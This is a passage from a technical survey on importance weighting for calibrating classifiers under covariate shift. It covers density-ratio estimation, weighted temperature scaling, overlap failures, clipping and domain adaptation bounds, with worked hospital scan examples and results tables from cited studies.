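Dividing by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = ρ q(x) / [(1 − ρ) p(x)]. Therefore

w(x) = [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose the pool has the 1,000 source scans and 500 unlabelled scans from the second hospital. It contains 200 source scans and 400 target scans of type B, so a perfect discriminator gives c(B) = 2/3. The odds are 2, and (1 − ρ)/ρ is also 2, so w(B) = 4. For type A, c(A) = 100/900 and the odds are 1/8, so w(A) = 0.25.

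The formula requires accurate probabilities from the discriminator. If the discriminator outputs 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.90, the odds are 99 instead of 9, and the weight is 11 times too large. Weighted calibration of the classifier therefore depends on the discriminator also being calibrated. The discriminator does at least have labels from both distributions, because developers know which hospital each scan came from.

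Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe alternatives that need no discriminator. Moment matching chooses weights that make averages over the source equal averages over the target. If half the source patients are 40 and half are 60, and the target's mean age is 55, weights of 0.5 and 1.5 match the means. With more varied ages, many sets of weights would do so, and most of them would be wrong. Kernel mean matching therefore compares a very large set of features at once. Let φ(x) be the list of features of x. With n source inputs x_i and m target inputs x′_j, the method chooses non-negative weights to minimise

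‖(1/n) Σ_i w_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j φ(x′_j)‖².

Expanding the square leaves only inner products of the form φ(x)·φ(x′). A kernel function computes these directly as similarities between pairs of inputs, so the list of features can be infinitely long.

Least-squares importance fitting looks for a function r(x) close to the true ratio. Its objective seems to require the unknown w(x), but expanding the square gives

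E_p[(r − w)²] = E_p[r²] − 2E_p[r w] + E_p[w²] = E_p[r²] − 2E_q[r] + constant.

The middle term changes because w(x) p(x) = q(x). The last term does not depend on r, so developers can ignore it. They estimate E_p[r²] from source inputs and E_q[r] from target inputs. A related method, KLIEP, instead minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the reweighted source distribution.

All these estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe one response, which is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results.

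### Flattening the weights

Large weights make an estimate depend on a few examples, so developers often use less extreme ones. Flattening replaces w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the A/B example, λ = 0.5 turns the weights 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. The weighted accuracy becomes 0.825, halfway between the source value of 0.90 and the target value of 0.75, while the effective sample size rises from 308 to 640. Another option is the relative weight q(x)/[(1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)], which cannot exceed 1/α, where α lies between 0 (full weighting) and 1 (no weighting).

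The best exponent depends on how badly the model is misspecified, how noisy the labels are and how accurate the estimated weights are, none of which developers know in advance. Shimodaira selected a single exponent with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss from the fit and a penalty for variance. Importance-weighted cross-validation also selects a single exponent, by trying several and multiplying each held-out error by its importance weight.

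In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) instead fit a linear model for each exponent λ = 0, 0.1, …, 1 and average the 11 fits. They choose how much each fit contributes by minimising the squared distance between the average's predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, plus a penalty for variance. The distance term favours full correction, which has the least bias in large samples, while the penalty favours stability. If the model is misspecified and the true importance weights are bounded, the average's excess target error approaches that of the best possible combination as the samples grow. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, fits with exponents near zero come to dominate the average. The method thus reproduces both halves of Shimodaira's result without requiring the user to know whether the model is correct. The proofs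 also require the error in the estimated importance weights to shrink fast enough.

The researchers tested the method on birth weights in the United States, with births from 2016 as the source and births from 2024 as the target. They drew small labelled samples 1,000 times and compared each method's squared error with that of the best method in the same draw. The table gives the average gap in hundredths of a squared kilogram:

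| Labelled births | No weighting | Full weighting | Average over exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

Averaging also did better than choosing one exponent by cross-validation. But full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size, so in these data the correction added more error through variance than it removed by reducing bias. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations when labels were few and noisy, and strong weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. These results support weakening the weights in small samples, but they concern squared error in linear models and do not show how averaging over exponents would affect a classifier's calibration.

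### Weighted temperature scaling

Pampari and Ermon applied the weighting identity to recalibration. Their method leaves the classifier as it is and changes only the loss used to fit the calibrator. For temperature scaling, it chooses the T that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) × [−log f_T(x_i)_{y_i}]

over held-out source examples, where f_T(x_i)_{y_i} is the probability of the true label after dividing the logits by T. In the A/B example, the unweighted loss gives T = 1 and the weighted loss gives T = 2, the right temperature for the second hospital. Dong and colleagues describe importance weighting as the mainstream approach to calibration under covariate shift, though they criticise its instability when the weights are large.

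The same change works for other calibrators. Pampari and Ermon also tested Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs. Platt scaling has more parameters than temperature scaling and can change the predicted label.

Their controlled experiment used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. The source and target contained the two classes in different proportions, so the experimenters knew the weights exactly. They trained a small convolutional network on each source and averaged the ECE on the target over ten random splits. "Target labels" means that they fitted the calibrator on labelled target images, which the weighted method never sees:

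| Class ratio, source to target | No calibration | Platt: unweighted | Platt: weighted | Platt: target labels | Temperature: unweighted | Temperature: weighted | Temperature: target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 to 4:1 | 13.4% | 16.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 2:5 to 3:4 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5:1 to 1:3 | 14.2% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 14.4% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
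| 2:3 to 5:1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the first task, weighting with known weights cut the ECE of Platt scaling from 16.3% to 4.0%, close to the 3.7% that target labels would have given. Unweighted Platt scaling was worse than no calibration on three of the four tasks.

This experiment changes the proportions of the labels, so it is a label shift. It is also a covariate shift if each image can have only one label. Suppose that x can only be a picture of class k. Then P(k | x) = 1 in both source and target, whatever the proportions, and

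q(x)/p(x) = q(k) p(x | k) / [p(k) p(x | k)] = q(k)/p(k).

An input's weight is therefore the same as its class's weight. Most CIFAR-10 images are clear enough for this to be approximately true. When the class ratio changes from 1:4 to 4:1, the weight is 4 for the first class and 0.25 for the second.

It would not be true of many medical images. In the earlier scan example, the probability of disease given a shadow was 0.9 at a hospital where half the patients had the disease, and 0.5 at one where a tenth did. Class weights of 0.2 for disease and 1.8 for health change the first probability from 0.9 to the correct 0.5. An input weight leaves it at 0.9, because it multiplies every scan with the shadow by the same number, whether or not the patient is ill. The CIFAR-10 experiment cannot distinguish the two corrections because they coincide for the images it used.

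Pampari and Ermon also tested weighting on CIFAR-10 under varied conditions. As the class ratios in source and target moved further apart, unweighted temperature scaling did increasingly worse than calibration with target labels, while the weighted version continued to do about as well. With few held-out examples, however, the weighted version could do worse than the unweighted one. Adding enough random noise to the true weights made weighted scaling worse than no calibration.

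### Calibration with estimated weights

The noise test matters because real applications depend on estimated weights. Pampari and Ermon estimated them for Office-31, which contains photographs of 31 kinds of object from Amazon product pages (A), a webcam (W) and a high-resolution DSLR camera (D). They trained a discriminator on the final-layer features of a large image network. These are the ECEs on the target:

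| Source to target | No calibration | Platt: unweighted | Platt: weighted | Temperature: unweighted | Temperature: weighted | Temperature: target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 3.8% | 8.2% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| A to W | 3.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| D to A | 14.7% | 27.8% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| D to W | 15.8% | 9.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
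| W to A | 4.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| W to D | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Weighted temperature scaling did better than the unweighted version on three pairs and worse on the other three. Weighting cut the ECE from 13.6% to 3.9% with webcam photographs as the source and Amazon photographs as the target. In the opposite direction, it raised the ECE from 4.5% to 8.1%, more than twice the ECE without calibration. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the discriminator overfitted when the source was Amazon, which has far more images than the other two collections, or that the calibrators had too few held-out images.

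Another 14 tasks used classifiers whose training also brought source and target features closer together. Across all 20 tasks with estimated weights, weighting improved temperature scaling, the better default, on 11 and worsened it on 9. It improved Platt scaling on 18, worsened it on one and made no difference on the other. Platt scaling benefited more partly because its unweighted version was poor, doing worse than no calibration on 11 of the 20 tasks.

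A disappointing result like this does not show that the covariate shift assumption is false. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) lists four possible causes: the relation between input and label has changed, the source does not cover the target, the method for estimating weights cannot represent the true ratio, or there is too little data. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge another model's answer by stating the probability that it is correct. They fitted calibrators on one kind of task, such as arithmetic, and applied them to another, such as summarisation.

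To check that weighting worked at all, one experiment used a shift constructed so that weighting had to matter. Answers with scores below the median were right 75% of the time, and answers above it only 25%. The version of Platt scaling used can never map a higher score to a lower probability, so the best it can do is give every answer the same probability. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so the unweighted calibrator gave target answers too low a probability, and weighting corrected this.

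The controls confirmed that the implementation worked, but weighting still failed between real tasks. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to how they represented the text. Their discriminator used only the words of the questions, although the judges had also read the answers. It also had only 24 source questions and 16 target questions to learn from in each transfer, so a shortage of data may have contributed.

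### Whether weights affect deep networks

Another objection would hold even if developers knew the weights exactly. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights in the training loss gradually stop affecting a deep network as it trains. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs.

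The labels predicted for a test image under different weightings, of which there were 17, matched 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison somewhat favours the first figure because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks. Still, even extreme weights had little lasting effect.

The explanation is that the network can classify every training example correctly. A misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where it makes them. A network that fits everything has no such choice to make. It can keep reducing its loss by enlarging its logits, and the loss then comes mainly from the examples closest to the decision boundary. If an example's margin (its signed distance from the boundary, measured in logits) is m, its weighted loss is approximately

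w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 is thus equivalent to reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. This matters when margins are around 5, but less and less as they grow without limit.

Xu, Ye and Ruan made this argument precise in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). They proved that, for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, and the importance weights affect only how quickly it does so. They also proved that, for a class of neural networks, the margin approaches its maximum as the penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero, regardless of the importance weights.

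The convergence can be very slow. Xu and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it. Byrd and Lipton also saw slow convergence when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore still affect a network after brief training.

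L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also restored some of the effect of weighting, because it stops the logits from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But with early stopping or L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and the weighting identity does not determine either.

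Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the labels at random. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the flipped labels too. This second test addressed the objection that the weights might have had no reason to matter with the original labels. A clear picture of a cat is a cat under any class ratio, so the ideal predictions do not depend on the weights.

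Vo's (2025) replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found the same fading on cats and dogs, with all the weightings converging by about epoch 230. It also tested a covariate shift, in which the network had to tell animals from vehicles while the proportions of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, changed. Weighting made almost no difference, but this result provides little evidence about weighting because test accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, even for the network trained without any shift. The other experiments by Vo and by Byrd and Lipton used class weights and measured which labels the networks chose, not how confident they were.

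### Why a calibrator still responds to weights

Defenders of weighted recalibration can accept all these findings, because a calibrator with one parameter cannot fit every example. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, so it cannot correct a misclassified held-out image. Sharpening the probabilities lowers the loss on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, and the weights determine how much each example counts towards the total.

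With two labels, temperature scaling is a logistic regression with a single coefficient, β = 1/T. Let m_i be the gap between the two logits for example i, and let r_i be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibrated confidence is σ(βm_i), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives

Σ_i w_i m_i [r_i − σ(βm_i)] = 0.

In the A/B example, every gap is log 9, so the condition holds when the confidence equals the weighted accuracy. That accuracy is 0.90 without weights, which gives β = 1, and 0.75 with weights, which gives β = 0.5 and T = 2. Training for longer cannot change the optimal β, because the loss has a single minimum at a finite value.

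Theory and experiment both support the reply. Xu and colleagues proved that when data are not linearly separable, the weights determine a unique solution on the non-separable part. Vo observed this on two crescent-shaped groups of points. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still affected the boundary of a logistic regression, which could not separate the groups, but not that of a neural network, which could. The most direct evidence is Pampari and Ermon's controlled experiment, where known weights cut the ECE of temperature scaling from 12.4% to 3.0% without changing the network.

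Weighting doesn't help if the model makes no errors on the held-out set, and it helps little if the only errors have weights close to zero. If a single temperature already gives the right probability for every input, weighting only makes the estimate of that temperature noisier, as Shimodaira's result implies. Even the right temperature for the target still gives the A and B scans the same confidence.

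More flexible calibrators could become insensitive to weights in the same way as deep networks. Matrix scaling on CIFAR-100 has about twice as many parameters as Guo and colleagues had held-out images, so it might classify all of those images correctly. The effect of the weights would then depend on how long the fit runs. Platt scaling on Office-31 is also flexible, since a full logistic regression on 31 outputs has 992 parameters. But Pampari and Ermon found that weighting cut its ECE from 27.8% to 6.0% when the source was DSLR photographs and the target was photographs from Amazon.

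## When the training data do not cover the deployment inputs

The importance weight has the source density in its denominator, so it is large where source inputs are rare and is undefined where there are none. Weighting therefore works only to the extent that the source covers the target.

### Kinds of overlap

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) mentions credit scoring, where overlap can fail. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it grants the loan, so it has no labels for rejected applicants. If it rejected everyone below a certain income, reweighting its customers cannot represent those applicants.

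Overlap can also hold while the weights have no upper limit, and this is sometimes harmless. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x. The weight −log x grows without limit near 0, but it exceeds 10 for only about one source input in 22,000, and the mean squared weight is 2. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) makes the same point with two bell curves of equal width and means 0 and 0.05, which are almost indistinguishable even though the ratio between them is unbounded.

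Even under strict overlap, the ceiling M on the weights can be very large. The table below varies the share of type B scans at the first hospital, while the second hospital always has 20% A and 80% B:

| Share of B in the source | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 4 | 3.25 | 308 |
| 1% | 0.202 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
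| 0.1% | 0.200 | 800 | 640 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 0.2 | undefined | 0.04 | 1,000 |

Strict overlap holds when B scans make up 0.1% of the source distribution. But a sample of 1,000 source scans has a 37% chance of containing no B scans, and developers who draw such a sample are no better off than those in the last row.

### How missing coverage goes unnoticed

The last row is the worst case, even though it has the highest effective sample size. If the first hospital has only A scans, each has a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2. Many implementations normalise the weights by dividing them by their average, which makes every weight 1. The weighted accuracy is then 0.95, but the true accuracy at the second hospital is 0.75. The effective sample size cannot detect this error because it measures only how unequal the weights are.

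The unnormalised weights do. Their average over the source equals the share of the target that the source covers:

E_p[w(x)] = Σ q(x), summed over inputs with p(x) > 0.

Here the average weight is 0.2 instead of 1, so 80% of the target is missing from the source. Normalising the weights removes this evidence but does not supply the missing data. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, point out that normalising multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it cannot correct their relative sizes. Their method trains a network to output weights whose average is constrained to be 1. This constraint is sensible under overlap, which they assume, but it would hide the problem on the A-only source.

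An average weight of 1 does not prove coverage either, because a domain discriminator that cannot distinguish hospital A's scans from hospital B's gives every scan a weight of 1. The weights are computed only on source examples, so it also helps to check the discriminator's output on target inputs. If a good discriminator assigns a large group of hospital B's scans a probability near 1 of coming from hospital B, that is a sign that the source data don't cover them.

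### How unequal weights add variance

Suppose that overlap holds and the weights are exact. Let L be a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Since L² ≤ 1, the weighted loss satisfies E_p[w²L²] ≤ E_p[w²], and the variance of its average over n source examples is at most E_p[w²]/n. Cortes and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for a fixed model. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

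target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] log(1/δ)/n).

The term containing the largest weight shrinks as 1/n, while the term containing the mean squared weight shrinks only as 1/√n, so the mean square matters more in large samples. In the original A/B example, M = 4 and E_p[w²] = 3.25. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the two terms add up to 0.147, compared with 0.079 without a shift.

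The same quantity determines the effective sample size. Enabe and Provasi show that if the weights average 1, the ratio of effective to actual sample size approaches 1/E_p[w²] as the sample grows. In the A/B example, the mean squared weight is 3.25, which gives the effective sample size of 308.

When the weights are unbounded but their mean square is finite, Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee whose error term shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). They also show that a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on the mean square. If the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough and the models under comparison include one that is always wrong, then with some fixed probability the weighted estimate for at least one model is off by at least √((E_p[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

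The mean square can also be infinite. It equals the integral of q²/p, and for two normal distributions this integrand behaves in the tails like

exp(−x²/σ_q² + x²/(2σ_p²)),

where σ_p² and σ_q² are the source and target variances. The integral is finite only if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. Cortes and colleagues saw the effect in a two-dimensional experiment in which source and target were both mixtures of two Gaussians. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 of the target's, which puts the variance ratio at 1.8, weighted training soon succeeded. When it was 0.3 of the target's, the test error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

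### Why many features make it worse

Let the source inputs have d independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every mean in the target be 0.5. For one feature and a shift of δ, the weight is exp(δx − δ²/2), so

E_p[w²] = exp(−δ²) E_p[exp(2δx)] = exp(−δ²) exp(2δ²) = exp(δ²).

Independent features multiply, which gives exp(0.25d) for δ = 0.5:

| Features | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 labels | Labels needed for an effective 100 |
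|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779 | 128 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 82 | 1,220 |
| 20 | 148 | 6.7 | 14,800 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | far below 1 | 7 × 10¹² |

If each feature shifts by a modest half a standard deviation, importance weighting reduces precision only slightly with one feature but makes the estimates useless with 100, even when the weights are known exactly.

The usual diagnostics understate the problem. With 100 features, the weights of 1,000 source examples would typically average about 0.06 instead of the true average of 1, because the sample would miss the rare examples with very large weights. A single example would carry more than half the total weight. The effective sample size computed from those weights would be about 3, and the formula can never give less than 1, however severe the shift. A low average weight can therefore mean either that the source lacks part of the target or that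 it contains that part too rarely to show up. In both cases, a developer with a fixed sample has no examples from that part of the target.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a more general result that does not depend on the thin tails of the normal distributions in this example. They compare treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to source and target.

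Let μ_p and μ_q be the mean inputs in source and target, and let a be a direction of length one. Since w − 1 averages to zero over the source,

a·μ_q − a·μ_p = E_p[(w − 1)(a·x − a·μ_p)] ≤ sd(w) × sd(a·x),

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and both standard deviations are over the source. Choosing a to point from μ_p to μ_q gives

‖μ_q − μ_p‖² ≤ λ Var(w),

where λ is the largest variance of the source inputs in any direction. Under strict overlap the weights lie between some b and M, and a quantity with mean 1 between those limits has a variance of at most (1 − b)(M − 1). The right side then stays fixed, however many features there are, as long as λ does not grow. The average difference per feature can be at most √(λ Var(w)/d), which tends to zero.

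If the weights lie between 1/9 and 9, their variance is at most 7.1. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the average difference in means is then at most 0.60 standard deviations for 20 features and 0.27 for 100. An average shift of 0.5 is impossible with more than 28 features. Even without bounds on the weights, the inequality implies that a shift of 0.5 in each of 100 such features gives a mean squared weight of at least 26 and an effective sample size of at most 38 per 1,000 labels, whatever the shape of the distributions.

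D'Amour and colleagues describe two cases in which the bound matters less. In the first, the features are highly correlated, so λ grows with d and the bound stops tightening. This may apply to images, where neighbouring pixels vary together. In the second, a few features contain all the information about which group an input belongs to, so strict overlap in those features implies strict overlap in all of them.

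They also derive a result that developers can check directly. Under strict overlap, every input has at least probability η of coming from each group, so no discriminator can exceed 1 − η accuracy. A discriminator with 99% accuracy on new inputs therefore rules out any η above 0.01. If the source and target pools are the same size, some weights must also be at least 50. This is because capping the weights at M would make the two densities share an area of at least 1/M, and the discriminator's error rate is at least half that area.

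### Two worlds that look the same

Larger samples reduce variance but do not fix a lack of overlap between source and target. Let U be the set of inputs that occur in the target but never in the source, and let m be its share of the target. For a fixed model, consider two worlds that are identical outside U. The model's predictions on U are all right in the first world and all wrong in the second.

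Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because the source has no inputs in U whose labels could disagree with the target's. The labelled source examples and the unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution in both worlds. Any method that uses only these data must therefore give the same estimate of the target accuracy in both (or the same distribution of estimates, if the method is randomized). But the two true accuracies differ by m, so in at least one world the estimate is off by m/2 or more.

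*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same argument about training a classifier. Two labelling rules that agree outside U but give opposite labels on U produce the same source data, so no learner can guarantee a low target error under both.

In the A-only example, U contains the B scans and m = 0.8. The accuracy at the second hospital could be anything from 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 to 0.19 + 0.80 = 0.99. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.59, which could still be wrong by 40 points. Any confidence of 0.5 or more that a method assigns to the B scans could also be too high by at least 50 points.

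Making the inputs look similar doesn't remove the problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem in which covariate shift holds and the divergence between the two input distributions is small, yet the learner's target error exceeds one half with high probability. This divergence measures only the differences that the chosen class of classifiers can detect. Suppose a blood test gives whole-number readings, with the even numbers from 0 to 98 in the source and the odd numbers from 1 to 99 in the target. No single cut-off separates the two groups by more than 2 percentage points, but they share no readings. If all the source patients are healthy and all the target patients are ill, a learner that fits the source perfectly can be wrong about everyone in the target.

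Such worlds are arguably contrived, since labels rarely reverse exactly where the training data end. A method that assumes the relation between input and label changes smoothly may well extrapolate correctly, but its success then comes from that assumption rather than from the weights, and the source data provide no test of that assumption inside U. The argument also has little force when U is small. If U makes up 5% of the target, the possible accuracies span only 5 points. Finally, the argument assumes that there are no target labels. Labels for 100 B scans would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy on B scans with a standard error of about 5 points.

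### Clipping the weights

When overlap holds but some weights are huge, the simplest reply is to clip them, replacing w(x) with the smaller of w(x) and a limit c. Like flattening, this reduces the variance but biases the estimate toward the source average. Take the first hospital with 1% of B scans, and a sample of 990 A scans and 10 B scans. The true accuracy at the second hospital is 0.75, and the weights are normalised after clipping:

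| Largest weight allowed | Expected estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (no clipping) | 0.750 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 40 | 0.783 | 0.033 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.126 |
| All weights equal | 0.948 | 0.198 | 0.007 | 0.198 |

Clipping the weights at a limit between 20 and 40 works best here, but the gain is small, and finding that limit requires knowing the model's accuracy on B. A limit of 10 is worse than no clipping, although it cuts the standard error by more than half. Cortes and colleagues also warn that clipping the weights does not always improve performance.

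Clipping removes weight from inputs that are rare in the source, which the model has usually trained on least. The clipped estimate therefore tends to overstate accuracy on the target, and a temperature fitted with clipped weights would leave some of the overconfidence in place. The standard error does not reflect this bias and falls steadily as the clipping limit gets stricter.

### Estimating unbounded weights

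Liu and colleagues address a different difficulty, which is that most theory for estimated weights assumes a ceiling. They first estimate the relative weight, which in terms of w(x) is

φ(x) = w(x) / (αw(x) + 1 − α).

They then truncate the estimate just below its ceiling of 1/α and convert it back to the weight w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). The truncation limits the weight to at most D, which rises with the number of unlabelled inputs, so the truncation bias disappears as that number grows.

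When a weight is large, a small error in φ causes a large error in the recovered weight. With α = 0.5, a weight of 80 corresponds to φ = 1.975, and an error of 0.01 in φ changes the recovered weight to about 56 or 132. This sensitivity helps explain why the method needs so much data. The theory assumes that the average of w^m over the source is finite for some m above 2, but the bound on the error of the weights shrinks only if m is above 4. The method needs unlabelled samples of order n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) to learn from n labels at nearly the best possible rate, whatever the smoothness of the relation between input and output. Here ι measures the smoothness of φ and is at least 0.5. For ι = 0.5 the order is n², so 1,000 labels would require roughly a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

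Such numbers are realistic for web text but less so for scans from one new hospital. The results are also for kernel regression under squared error, and Liu and colleagues say that the bias from their successive steps may slow convergence. More importantly, estimating the weights better does not make them more equal. In the Gaussian example with 20 features, the effective sample size of 6.7 already assumes exact weights. Where the source has no inputs, the density ratio is undefined and cannot be estimated.

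### Declining to predict

The remaining reply is to accept the two-worlds argument and make no predictions for the uncovered inputs. If the second hospital uses the model only on A scans, then 0.95 is the right accuracy for its predictions, and the source labels support it. However, four in five patients would then get no prediction.

A learner can also refuse to predict on an entire target sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs and must either return a predictor with low target error or reject the target sample. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, because the learner may reject the sample whenever the source data leave the target labels too uncertain. Rejecting the whole sample would be wasteful, though, if only a few inputs lie outside the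 region the source data cover.

Statisticians who study treatment effects often trim their data by dropping the inputs that a discriminator can assign to one group with near certainty. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that trimming changes the population to which the answer applies. A trimmed estimate of the ECE would likewise describe only the patients who remain, and they may be the easier cases.

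Trimming can also discard most of the data when there are many features. Suppose developers keep only inputs whose probability of coming from the target lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Even the best discriminator must be wrong on at least 10% of the inputs they keep, so the share kept is at most ten times its overall error rate. D'Amour and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for any threshold. If the discriminator is 99% accurate, developers must discard at least 90% of the inputs. In the Gaussian example with equal pools, this rule would keep 43% of the inputs with 20 features and about 2% with 100.

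The model may be able to handle many of the discarded inputs. A discriminator can use a scanner's background noise to identify a scan as the second hospital's with near certainty, even though the noise has no bearing on whether the patient has a tumour. D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest changing the features instead of the sample, by removing information that separates the groups but isn't needed to answer the question. Learned feature maps apply the same idea to importance weighting.

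## The case for learning a feature map before reweighting

Developers can compute importance weights on a few features of each input instead of on the whole input. Let ψ be a feature map and z = ψ(x) the features of x. If overlap holds, the weight of a feature value is the average weight of the source inputs that share it:

q(z)/p(z) = E_p[w(x) | ψ(x) = z].

Averaging cannot make the weights more unequal, so it never raises the mean squared weight. In the earlier example with 20 Gaussian features, each shifted by half a standard deviation, 1,000 labels gave an effective sample size of 6.7. With a map that keeps one feature, the effective sample size is 779. A map can also create overlap where the raw inputs have none, for example by discarding the second hospital's scanner noise and keeping the size of each shadow.

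The gain is real only if the label probabilities given z are the same at both hospitals, and covariate shift in x does not ensure that.

### A bound on the target error

The theoretical argument for matching the features comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two labels. Let H be a set of such classifiers, and let ε_p(h) and ε_q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Take any two classifiers h and h′ in H and compare how often they disagree in each distribution. The divergence d is twice the largest difference:

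d = 2 max |P_q(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_p(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|.

Finally, let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest total error over both distributions, and let J = ε_p(h*) + ε_q(h*). Then for every h in H,

ε_q(h) ≤ ε_p(h) + d/2 + J.

The proof compares h with h*. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_q(h) ≤ ε_q(h*) + P_q(h ≠ h*). The disagreement rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most d/2. The source rate is at most ε_p(h) + ε_p(h*), because at least one of the two classifiers is wrong wherever they disagree. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, d/2 = 0.08 and J = 0.04, the target error is at most 17%.

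Developers can measure the source error from labels and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but they cannot measure J because it includes an error rate on the target. If J is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and source labels are a poor guide to the target whatever the features look like. Ben-David and colleagues assume a small J instead of covariate shift.

The guarantee also needs a margin for estimating d from a sample. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the margin is

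4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For v = 10, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is already 0.20. It exceeds 1 once v passes about 255, and deep networks are far more flexible than that. For them the bound is a reason to try something and not a number to rely on.

An earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, applied the same reasoning to the choice of features. It approximates the divergence by training a linear classifier to tell source features from target features. If that classifier's error rate is e, the distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when it can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The researchers took a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained it on the *Wall Street Journal*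 and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features:

| Features | Training loss on the source | Distance between source and target | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

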